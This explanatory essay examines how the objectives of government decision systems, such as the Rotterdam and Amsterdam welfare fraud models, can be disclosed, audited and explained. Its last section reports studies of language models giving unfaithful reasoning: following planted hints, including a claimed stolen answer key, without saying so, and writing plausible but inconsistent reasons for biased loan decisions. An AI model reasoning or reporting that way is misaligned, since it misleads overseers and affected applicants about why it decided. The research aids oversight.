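People can only ask for an explanation if they know or suspect that a system was involved. In Australia, federal agencies must publish information about their functions and decision-making powers, and the rules they use to make decisions. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which oversees this duty, checked the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. A law-firm summary on Mondaq reports the results, and iTnews reports two of them.

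| What the agency's required information contained | Agencies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that it uses automated decision-making | 4 | 17% |
| A reference to automated decision-making, without confirming its use | 9 | 39% |
| No mention of it | 10 | 43% |

All 23 agencies had at least some of the information the scheme requires on their websites, but none had published guidelines or policies on automated decisions. According to iTnews, even the agencies that disclosed using automated decisions were unclear about how they used them.

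Some of the 19 agencies may have had nothing to disclose, because the Commissioner picked agencies that were allowed to automate decisions, whether or not they did. A citizen reading the websites can't tell, because an agency with nothing to report looks the same as one that failed to report. An agency that doesn't automate any decisions could easily fix this by publishing a short statement saying so.

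The Commissioner recommended that agencies disclose which types of automation they use, list the decisions involved with examples, and publish the principles they follow. A refused applicant would then know that a computer had played a part, but none of these recommendations would require an agency to reveal a system's target variable or error rate. The royal commission into Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly claimed debts from welfare recipients, had already gone further by recommending that agencies explain in plain language how an automated process works.

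Australia's privacy law goes further than the UK's in one respect. According to Mondaq, from 10 December 2026 the privacy policy of any organisation under that law must say so if software takes decisions with serious consequences for people, or plays a large part in them. Because the duty covers programs that only shape decisions, an agency can't avoid it just by having an official sign them. But a privacy policy describes types of data and decisions, so it doesn't explain why a particular person was refused.

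The government also plans a framework to regulate automated decisions across federal agencies, and has put the Attorney-General in charge of developing it. iTnews reports that the stated aim is "fair, accurate and transparent government decision-making". For transparency, the most useful test will be whether the framework requires agencies to publish what each system predicts and how they checked it, because neither the Commissioner's recommendations nor the privacy rule would require this.

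### Disclosing the objective instead of explaining the decision

Coglianese and Lehr (2019) argue in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* that US agencies can lawfully use machine learning without explaining how a model reached each result. They distinguish "fishbowl transparency", letting the public see what the government holds and does, from "reasoned transparency", giving reasons for a decision. They think complex models mainly threaten reasoned transparency, but that American courts require less of it than critics assume.

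Their argument goes through three legal standards, testing each on the hardest kind of case, in which the algorithm's output settles the outcome.

The rationality test, which the Houston scores passed, is the least demanding legal standard. Coglianese and Lehr think an agency can meet it by disclosing only the outcome variable (the label) and the objective function (the training objective).

When the agency decides an individual's case, the Constitution also requires fair procedure. The agency should show the person the data it holds about them, disclose how often the algorithm is wrong on test data, and verify that it ran the algorithm correctly. Joshua Kroll and colleagues have proposed cryptographic methods for the last step. The agency can publish a *commitment*, a sealed fingerprint of its model, before it makes any decisions, so that it can't secretly swap the model later. It can then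 use a *zero-knowledge proof* to show that a result came from the committed model without revealing the model.

The most demanding standard applies when a court reviews whether an agency's action was "arbitrary and capricious". The agency then has to justify its choice of outcome variable and objective function under its statute, and show that the algorithm performs as intended. Coglianese and Lehr add that courts shouldn't need to look inside an algorithm, because they don't insist on looking into officials' minds.

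The case law gives their view some support. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant complained that the company behind a risk-assessment tool would not reveal how it weighted the factors in his score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the complaint, partly because the company had published its list of variables and he could check his own answers for mistakes. The Houston teachers had more success with their claim of unfair procedure, but Coglianese and Lehr point out that the school district might still have won at trial with further evidence.

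Their proposal requires little disclosure, but it is valuable because it puts the target variable first. In the hospital case, an outsider who read "outcome variable: total medical spending next year" could have seen that the software was not predicting illness. Even many accurate explanations of individual scores might never have revealed this. The two towns where the payslip and the address contributed identically to the score would have had to disclose different labels. CK would have learned what her score predicted from Coglianese and Lehr's list, though not from the Vienna expert's. An agency can make these disclosures even when its model is too complex for anyone to explain.

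The claim that these two disclosures show the algorithm "in fact attempted to achieve" the stated goal is too strong, because they show only which goal the training procedure used. The trained model can follow a different rule, as the payslip example shows. Suppose the town makes every disclosure on Coglianese and Lehr's list to an applicant who sent a complete form on paper.

| Disclosure | What the town could truthfully report |
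|---|---|
| Outcome variable | Whether the payslip is missing, labelled correctly by staff |
| Objective function | The standard formula for yes-or-no labels |
| The applicant's data | Form sent on paper, payslip enclosed |
| Errors on test data | None in 50 past files held back from training |
| Verification | The town ran the committed model correctly |

An authority could disclose all of this and still use a model that flags paper forms and gets every one of the next year's 200 applications wrong. This applicant could at least win her own case, since she knows that she enclosed a payslip. She would have more difficulty if the label were "payment found to be wrong", because no single document would disprove the prediction. In either case, she would not learn from the disclosures that the paper form caused the flag, or that 99 other people had the same problem.

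The outcome variable can also mislead readers when the model has learned what it was trained to learn. Readers may take "an inspector found an error" as a fair label for wrong payments, without knowing that the town counted files nobody had opened as correct. Test data with the same gap would make the model look accurate.

Coglianese and Lehr compare an algorithm to a thermometer. An inspector who penalises a restaurant for storing food too warm doesn't have to explain how the thermometer works, as long as it is accurate and the inspector used it properly. But anyone can check a thermometer against an independent reference, such as melting ice. If the town tests its model against more flags from caseworkers, it learns only how well the model predicts flags. An equivalent check for the model would use a random sample of applications that inspectors investigate in full, whatever their scores.

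Coglianese and Lehr explicitly set aside governments that use algorithms to deceive people, and they acknowledge that agencies may lack the expertise to use the technology well. But a disclosed objective can differ from the real one without bad faith or unusual carelessness, as in the payslip example.

A demanding court could close much of this gap without asking for an explanation of each decision. It could require the agency to disclose how staff produced the labels and to run stress tests on recent cases. This would fit Coglianese and Lehr's third standard, under which an agency must show that its algorithm achieves the objectives it claims. But they observe that American courts defer considerably to agencies on what counts as sufficient reasoning, so a judge might accept the 50 old files.

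A case about a system like the town's might never reach a judge. Coglianese and Lehr note that using algorithms to choose targets for law enforcement would presumably fall outside both the federal freedom of information law and the main statute on judicial review of agencies. An American agency that used a model only to decide whom to inspect might therefore not have to disclose the model's objective or its error rate.

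## Reading the design records and the model

The most direct way to find out what a decision system optimises is to read its design records, run the model, and compare both with the stated purpose. An auditor who saw the town's project notes would learn within an hour that the model's label was a caseworker's flag. Few outsiders see such notes, because disclosure laws rarely cover them. But Rotterdam and Amsterdam have both let journalists examine their welfare models closely, and the two cases show roughly how much an auditor can learn this way.

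### Getting the records

Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes how the newsroom obtained Rotterdam's model. It sent more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries, seeking the training data, the code and the model file (the trained model in a form that a computer can run). Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam would share its code. The city also handed over a list of inputs, its evaluations of the model and its data scientists' handbook. It released the model file when it faced possible court action.

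The reporters spent nearly two years on requests and negotiation, but part of their investigation still depended on data that Rotterdam disclosed by accident. The city had refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each input instead. When the reporters looked at the source code of the file containing the charts, they found the real records, without names or postcodes.

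American agencies tend to release less. In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, Feathers (2023) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a non-profit, obtained contracts for the fraud-detection program Fraudcaster. The contracts required the supplier to deliver validation tests, but when the Center asked for the results, agencies stonewalled or called them confidential. Feathers usually doesn't ask for code or training data, because American agencies and appeal bodies have treated these as protected when a private company built the system.

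### From the label to the test results

An auditor should start with the specification and the label, because they are short and a mismatch between them may be enough to show that the model's real objective differs from the stated one. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it wanted to discover changes in people's circumstances quickly, so that nobody received too much or too little for long. Its model learned from people the city had already investigated, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". Neither label identified people who were receiving too little. "Yes fraud" also included unintentional breaches, so the model had to find a pattern common to people who cheat and people who misread a form. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a republished WIRED article, argues that this made the model bad at predicting either.

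The auditor should next check who is in the training records and how they got there. Rotterdam's records covered 12,707 people. About half had the fraud label, compared with 21 per cent of the recipients the city checked at random. Others had come to the city's attention through anonymous tips or themed checks, such as one on all the men in a postcode, so the data had the selective labels problem. Only 52 people were under 27, while a representative set would have had about 880. Age was nevertheless the most important input, and younger people got higher scores.

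The code contains choices that may not appear in the specification. Rotterdam's caseworkers could write comments about a recipient, and the code turned any comment into a 1 and a blank field into a 0. A comment that someone showed a desire to achieve results therefore had the same effect as a comment that they showed none. The caseworkers' manual didn't mention that their comments would be used in a risk score. The code also included a script to test whether the model flagged some groups more than others. The city never ran this script, though it told the reporters that it had run similar tests. An auditor who finds a safeguard in the code should therefore ask for its output.

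The test results show whether the system can predict even its own label. Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50 per cent more accurate at finding fraud than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance curve for Lighthouse Reports, called it "essentially random guessing". That seems a little harsh. If the 50 per cent refers to the hit rate, and random checks find 21 breaches per 100 people, the model would find about 32. The city would still be investigating 68 people who had done nothing wrong, some of them with home visits.

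Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that officials could have foreseen the trouble from the list of inputs alone, which is much easier to obtain than a model. They interpreted a Rotterdam alderman's public letter listing the indicators in light of the history of Dutch welfare policy, where they find a long-standing suspicion of migrant mothers. Their approach would have raised the right questions before anyone was harmed. However, a list of inputs doesn't show the direction or size of each input's effect. The model flagged people with poor Dutch more often, as one might expect, but flagged people recorded as Turkish speakers less often than average. The reporters could learn this only by running the model.

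### Changing one thing about a person

To test the effect of gender, Lighthouse Reports made two copies of the training data, one with everyone listed as a man and one with everyone listed as a woman. It scored both copies and compared each person's two scores. Only gender differed between the copies, so it must have caused any difference in a person's scores. The reporters also compared the real men and women in the data, whose scores could also differ for other reasons, such as age.

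The two comparisons can give different answers. Parents were almost 1.7 times as common in the highest-scoring tenth as among everyone scored. When the reporters made everyone a parent of one child and changed nothing else, the figure fell to 1.09, so most of the excess came from things that tend to go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. Isolating the effect of gender made it larger. Real women scored about 0.01 higher than real men on average, but changing only the gender produced a gap of almost 0.02 and made women 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the top tenth. Changing all the inputs that measure Dutch proficiency from good to poor made people 2.22 times as likely to be in the top tenth.

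Sometimes the reporters had to change several inputs together, because a person with two children can't also have "parent" set to false. They found more than 130 such dependencies in the code and the data.

They also built whole profiles one step at a time. The WIRED article starts with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam and turns him into "Sara", a single mother with money problems. The city's list ranked about 30,000 people, and those above position 27,000 were at risk of investigation.

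| Change to the profile | Places moved | New position |
|---|---|---|
| Typical man | | 16,815 |
| Female | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggling to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

The positions are approximate because Lighthouse Reports didn't have the scores of all 30,000 recipients. Instead, it generated random scores with the average and spread the city had supplied. Some of the altered profiles also described people who were unlikely to exist, such as someone over 60 with a young child, and a model's behaviour on such cases may not matter much. The reporters repeated their tests on artificial data that resembled the training records and mostly got similar results.

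These tests show convincingly what raised a score, but not whether those factors were good signs of a breach. Testing that requires comparing decisions with outcomes. The city refused to release the outcomes of the investigations, so the reporters couldn't check whether the women, parents or young people who were flagged had broken the rules more often than others.

Rotterdam accepted the general findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. Earlier, however, according to the Pulitzer Center, the consultancy Accenture, which built the first version, had promised "unbiased citizen outcomes", and Rotterdam alderman Richard Moti had said there was "no bias in both the input and output". Anyone with the model file could by then have tested both claims in an afternoon, but nobody outside the city had it.

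### A model made of curves

Even with the file, nobody could understand Rotterdam's model just by reading it. It consisted of 500 decision trees, each of which applied up to nine yes-or-no tests to a person and produced a number. The program added up the 500 numbers and converted the total to a score. Men and women could go down different branches and face different tests, so gender had no single effect on the score, and being male could raise one person's score and lower another's.

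This makes it hard to write an honest letter to somebody the model selects. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, convened a panel of five officials, ombudsman's staff and academics to consider the case. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) give the panel's example in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, in which the city would have to tell people that so many of the trees selected them for their age and so many for their living arrangements. They concluded that the method could not be meaningfully explained to citizens, and that this made it practically impossible to object. They advised cities to use simpler methods, such as logistic regression, so that a letter could name an age range and a type of household.

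Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, which falls between the two. It computes

$$\hat{R}(x) = \sigma\left(b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k)\right)$$

where $b$ is a starting value, $k$ is the number of inputs (15 in Amsterdam), and $\sigma$ turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. Each $f_j$ is a curve that gives the contribution of one input at each of its values. In logistic regression every $f_j$ is a straight line, whereas here it can bend or jump. Training builds the curves from small trees, but each tree may look at only one input. The procedure adds a small tree for assets, then one for addresses, and so on through the inputs many times over, each tree correcting some of the error that remains. At the end it adds up all the trees for an input, which gives that input's curve. Some versions include extra terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader can view as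 a coloured grid.

Suppose the town builds one with three inputs and $b = -2$. For one applicant, the addresses curve contributes 0.8, the assets curve 0.9 and the past-benefits curve −0.3. Her total is −0.6 and her score is 0.35. Amsterdam's threshold of 0.56 corresponds to a total of 0.24, so she is well below it. But if the addresses curve rises from 0.8 to 1.7 at the next address, moving house once more would take her total to 0.3 and get her flagged. The same move would add 0.9 to the total of anyone with the same number of addresses, whatever their assets. Officials can see this jump on a graph, and decide whether it is absurd, before the model scores anybody.

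### Rudin's case, and its limits

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that developers should design models for high-stakes decisions to be understandable from the start. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she objects to the common approach of building a complex model and then using a second method to explain it. She argues that this is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do great harm to society.

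*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) takes the same position and explains how the field came to use black boxes for serious decisions. Machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing online adverts, where one more error hardly matters. Developers then applied the same methods to decisions where a single error can be serious, and most never tried to build an interpretable model. The paper questions whether such decisions ever require a black box. Its definition of a black box includes any model that its owner keeps secret, however simple.

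Results on tabular data support this view. The pneumonia model made of curves was about as accurate as the neural networks tried on an earlier dataset. Rotterdam's model used 315 inputs and 500 trees but achieved so little accuracy that a far simpler model could hardly have done much worse.

The case for interpretable models is weaker for images and free text. If the town's model has to read scanned forms, its raw inputs are millions of pixels, and nobody could learn anything from a curve for each one. Rudin still includes computer vision among the fields where interpretable models could potentially replace black boxes. But where a complex model really is more accurate, the simpler model's extra errors also harm people, for example when it misses a patient's sepsis.

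A readable curve can also mislead. In the town's payslip model, the old files did not determine how much "no payslip" and "on paper" each contributed. That split depended on accidents of training, and retraining could change it. An auditor who saw a large contribution from "no payslip" and a small one from "on paper" might still be reassured. El Aazani and colleagues add that simple profiles, including ones experts draw up by hand, can discriminate too.

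An authority can therefore follow Rudin's advice and still put a bad system into use. That is not a reason to prefer a black box, which can have the same faults and makes them harder to see.

### Smart Check

Amsterdam came close to doing that. Until 2007 the city visited every benefit applicant at home. More recently, according to an official's figures, over half of its investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the first screening from caseworkers. This account comes from the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

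The 15 inputs included an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had persuaded the city to drop some inputs, but opposed the whole project. The council wrote that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, and that scoring every applicant was therefore disproportionate.

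The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, with labels that recorded whether a case had been worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports points out that over 50 per cent of these cases had the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers in the ordinary process flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Training on such a mixture has much the same effect as counting each worthy case about 13 times. By the weighting formula used earlier for the price of a mistake, with $w = 13.3$, a score of 0.56 then corresponds to a real chance of

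$$p = \frac{0.56}{0.56 + 13.3 \times 0.44} \approx 0.09$$

This figure is rough because it treats the 7 per cent as the true rate and assumes that worthy and unworthy cases in the training data resembled those among ordinary applicants. Still, a 9 per cent threshold makes sense only if a missed case is about ten times as bad as a needless investigation, which is odd for a city that wanted fewer investigations. To flag only applications with at least an even chance of being worth investigating, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.93.

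The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives the results for the original model by citizenship:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
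| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags in the group | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. An imperfect model generally can't equalise all four if the groups' true rates differ, so the city had to prioritise one. It chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. People with a non-Western nationality fared worst on that measure, with a rate almost twice that of people with a Western nationality.

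To correct this, the data scientists reweighted the training cases. Suppose there are 100 Western cases, of which 40 are worthy, and 100 non-Western cases, of which 60 are worthy. If each worthy Western case counts 1.25 times and each worthy non-Western case 0.83 times, both groups have a weighted total of 50 worthy cases. Swapping the two weights for the unworthy cases brings those to 50 in each group as well. Nationality was not an input, but the new weights flatten the curves for inputs that had acted as proxies for it. On the trial data, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and everyone else grew. The city later said it had not looked at whether applicants had children.

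In the summer of 2023 the city ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 live applications. The pilot led to more investigations, which were hardly more likely to find a problem than those under the old process. The bias had also reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men, although the original model had been biased against men. In November the alderman in charge stopped the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. The city went back to screening by caseworkers, which was also biased against women and Dutch nationals, according to its own analysis.

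The city's public entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, is out of date. It lists the system as out of use, but still describes the model as better than a staff member at judging which applications are worth investigating, and as treating groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### What the readable model did not predict

Because Amsterdam released its documents at the first request, outsiders could see that the model imitated a subjective judgement about who was worth investigating. They could also see that the training data contained far too many cases judged worth investigating, a clear warning that the model would flag too many people. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed that by raising the threshold.

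The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and nobody could have read it off the curves. For a group $g$, the measure the city cared about is

$$\text{share wrongly flagged} = \sum_{x:\;\hat{R}(x) > t} P(x \mid g)\;P(\text{not worth investigating} \mid x, g)$$

An auditor can see from the model file which applications are in the sum, namely those scoring above the threshold $t$. The two probabilities describe the applicants. They measure how common such applications are in the group and how often there is nothing wrong with them. Suppose the town's model flags everyone with three or more addresses, and half of those applications are fine. If 20 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B have that many addresses, the town wrongly flags 10 per cent of A and 5 per cent of B. If the proportions swap the following year, the bias reverses, although every curve stays the same.

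It is unknown whether something like this happened in Amsterdam, and chance may also have contributed to the gap. If half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of all applicants, a 22 per cent gap would mean that it wrongly flagged about 132 women and 108 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about one time in ten. The project manager wanted another 12 months of testing, which might have settled the question, but each month would have exposed real applicants to a model the city could not show to be fair.

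The sources also disagree about how the pilot worked. According to Lighthouse Reports' account of its methods, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications. The MIT Technology Review article says a human reviewed the same applications. A side-by-side comparison would have been much better evidence, and an authority planning a pilot should insist on one.

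### Tests that the authority runs

The reporters needed individual applicants' scores and outcomes to find the reversed bias for themselves, but the GDPR barred Amsterdam from sharing them. The two sides agreed on what Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls a remote access regime, the first of its kind as far as Lighthouse knows. The reporters wrote the tests and sent the code to the city. Officials ran it on the real records and returned only totals, such as how many women the model had flagged correctly and incorrectly.

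They did this for groups defined by gender, age, citizenship and parenthood, for the model before and after reweighting, and for the training data, the trial run and the pilot, so the reporters could follow the bias from one stage to the next. The reporters got results based on outcomes in Amsterdam without seeing any individual records, whereas in Rotterdam they had the records but not the outcomes.

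A city that runs the tests itself can make up the results, as Lighthouse Reports acknowledges. It saw no sign of this, and the figures largely agreed with internal reports that the city had not published. The results also embarrassed the city, and faked results would presumably have been more flattering. In a less cooperative city, an auditor who has the model file could hide some invented applications among the tests, score them independently and compare the scores. That would catch a city that ran a different model, but not one that lied about what its investigators had found. To detect that, somebody with the legal power to open case files, such as a data protection authority, would have to check a sample.

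Lighthouse Reports was more concerned that Amsterdam could not fully reproduce its own work. The city could not recreate how it had split its files into training and test sets. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, though they supported the same conclusions. A model usually does better on files it was trained on, so if nobody knows which files the city held back for testing, an auditor can't be sure that a good test result shows how the model performs on new files. The city could have avoided this by saving a list of the files in each set, the random seed and a copy of every version of the model.

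## Explanations of single decisions and how far they can be trusted

Few of the people a system selects ever see its model file or training records. At best they get an explanation of their own case. The authority might attribute a share of the score to each input, state what change would have led to a different result, or, if a language model assessed the case, pass on the reasons the model wrote. They can learn something from any of these explanations, but usually not what the system optimises.

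### Dividing a score among the inputs

Suppose the town's model has two inputs. Let $m$ be 1 if the payslip is missing and $p$ be 1 if the form came on paper. The model computes

$$f = 0.1 + 0.3m + 0.2p + 0.1mp$$

An applicant with both features scores 0.7, and one with neither scores 0.1. The town wants to tell the first applicant how much each feature contributed to the difference of 0.6. This is hard because 0.1 of that difference appears only when both features are present, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

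If the town starts from an applicant with neither feature and removes the payslip first, the score rises by 0.3, and switching to paper then adds another 0.3. If it switches to paper first, that adds 0.2 and the missing payslip adds 0.4. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley's solution, which he devised for sharing out what a team earns together, is to average over all the possible orders. The missing payslip then gets 0.35 and the paper form gets 0.25, which add up to 0.6. For $M$ inputs, the general formula is

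$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all inputs, and $v(S)$ is the score when the inputs in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before input $i$. With two inputs it is always one half, so the payslip's share is $\frac{1}{2}(0.4-0.1) + \frac{1}{2}(0.7-0.3) = 0.35$.

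*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used method based on this formula. The paper showed that, among explanations that add up contributions, only this one meets three conditions: the contributions account for the whole score, an absent input gets nothing, and an input doesn't lose credit when the model changes to rely on it more. The number of combinations doubles with each added input, so for many complex models software estimates the result from a sample of them. For models made of decision trees, such as Rotterdam's, a faster method can compute it exactly.

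LIME, a slightly older method, scores many altered copies of the applicant's file and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Lundberg and Lee point out that its developers chose those weights for the copies by rule of thumb, and the resulting explanation can violate the first or third condition.

The three conditions don't determine the baseline. Suppose the town compares the applicant with people who also applied on paper but enclosed a payslip. They score 0.3, so the difference is 0.4, and the formula attributes all of it to the missing payslip. The town could therefore tell the same applicant that her paper form added 0.25 or that it added nothing, and both statements would follow from the formula. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar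 example with two groups of people. Comparing a person with everyone instead of only with her own group moved almost all the credit from one input to the other.

SHAP can even give credit to an input that the model ignores. In the town's 200 old files, the 40 applications without a payslip were also the 40 on paper. A model that uses only the paper form, $f = 0.1 + 0.6p$, has an average score of 0.22 on these files. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the expected score given only the inputs in $S$. Anyone who knows that the payslip is missing can infer that the form came on paper and expect a score of 0.7, so the missing payslip and the paper form get 0.24 each. Software often assumes instead that the inputs are independent, which gives the missing payslip 0 and the paper form 0.48. An applicant who reads "SHAP values" at the top of a letter can't tell which version the town used.

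Even an attribution with a sensible baseline explains only how the inputs led to the score. The 0.35 for a missing payslip would be the same whether the score predicted fraud or just caseworkers' past suspicions. Bordt and colleagues, for example, trained one classifier on breast cancer records until it was 96 per cent accurate, and another of the same kind on random labels. The second couldn't have learned anything about cancer, but its SHAP charts were hard to distinguish from the first one's.

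### What would have changed the result

The EU's Court of Justice suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough for someone in CK's position. If the town checks everyone who scores above 0.5, it could write to the applicant who used a paper form and attached no payslip, "Had you attached your payslip, we would not have checked your application." This is true, since she would have scored 0.3. But she would also have avoided the check by applying online, which would have given her 0.4. A town that does not want to discuss how it treats paper forms can send only the first explanation.

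Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this kind of explanation and described how to compute one. Training keeps the records fixed and adjusts the model's weights. Their method keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the record. It looks for an altered record $x'$ that makes this quantity small:

$$\lambda\left(f(x') - y'\right)^2 + d(x, x')$$

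The first term measures how far the altered record's score is from the target $y'$, and the second measures how far the altered record is from the real one. The software starts from a random record, finds the best $x'$, increases $\lambda$ to give the first term more weight, and repeats until the score is close enough to $y'$. Different starting points can lead to different answers.

Somebody also has to define distance, for example by deciding whether one more child is a bigger change than €100 less rent. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that input typically varies between people and adding the results. This favours explanations that change only a few things.

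They showed why this matters with a model that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance test score. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and a test score of 18.3, they asked what would have led the model to predict average first-year grades. With a plain squared distance, the answer was a grade average of 8.4 and a test score of 20.6, although American grade averages normally stop at about 4. With their preferred distance, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the test score rose to 34.9.

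For students recorded as black, the computed changes included changing their race to white, which showed that the model's predictions depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race made no difference. Similarly, the town's sentence about the payslip is not evidence that the paper form was harmless.

Realistic data allow many possible explanations. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in a standard set of German credit records with 20 inputs. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals generated from one type of model also worked for another type that had made the same decision. Wachter and colleagues sensibly recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals and considering which facts they could change, but the authority still decides which counterfactuals to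 send.

If the town ranks applications and checks the top 100, whether the sentence about the payslip is true also depends on everyone else's scores. An applicant who follows the advice next year could still be in the top 100 because other applications have improved.

### Reasons that a language model writes

The town could also give its files to a language model and ask which ones to check. Many such models write out intermediate steps, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text resembles an official's notes, so an authority might present it as the reasons for the decision. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

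*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines faithfulness more exactly. The prompt should influence the answer only through the written reasoning. The reasoning must therefore include everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and changing the reasoning should change the answer.

A model's written reasoning often doesn't match how it reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that received a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation that led to 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, using an intermediate value of 0.8. Models also sometimes make a mistake in their written steps and still give the right answer without writing down the correction.

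Researchers can measure faithfulness without looking inside the model by planting a hint and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with different hints that all pointed to the same wrong answer. Young counted a model as influenced by the hint if it switched to that answer. Another model then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. The table covers the five hints that consisted of added text.

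| What the hint claimed | Influenced answers | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

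Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of the influenced answers, ranging from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best. They mentioned a stolen answer key more often than an expert's opinion. That is a bad sign for the town, because a benefits file may well contain a caseworker's opinion of the applicant, and a model could defer to that opinion without mentioning it.

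These rates are rough. When Young judged the same answers by a different method, the overall rate rose to 82.6 per cent, and one model's rate rose from 68.3 to 98.9 per cent. The wording of the hints probably matters too. Young reports that the original experiment, run by Chen and colleagues in 2025, found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. With more explicit hints, Young got 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

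An applicant would probably see only the model's final answer, not its chain of thought. Young's keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young concludes that the models suppress the information. The models may just be giving short answers to multiple-choice questions, but either way someone who read only the answer would miss what had influenced it.

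*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions without planted hints. This matters because planted hints are artificial, and results obtained with them might not apply to ordinary use. One way to detect unfaithful reasoning is to ask a model both whether A is taller than B and whether B is taller than A. If it answers yes to both and argues plausibly each time, its arguments can't reflect a consistent comparison.

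Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, came closest to testing the decisions an authority might make. They had seven language models decide on job, loan and university applications. Another model suggested features that might affect the decisions, and the researchers created two versions of each application that differed in only one feature. They looked for features that changed decisions significantly but were cited by the deciding model in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where its decision changed.

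In a test of loan decisions, researchers added a single sentence about religion to otherwise identical applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 92 approvals over 2,500 applications. It cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair, it called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem when it refused the application, but said good credit outweighed the same ratio when it approved the other. A judge who read either explanation alone would probably find it reasonable. The models openly cited some influential features, and the researchers excluded those.

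There is a reasonable case for trusting the chain of thought more on harder tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it for the task. A model that has to add up a year of irregular wages probably needs to write down the sums, and an auditor could check them. But a model can judge whether an applicant looks suspicious without writing anything down. The same paper cites evidence of "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. Arcuschin and colleagues note that even reasoning the model needs may leave out some of what influenced it.

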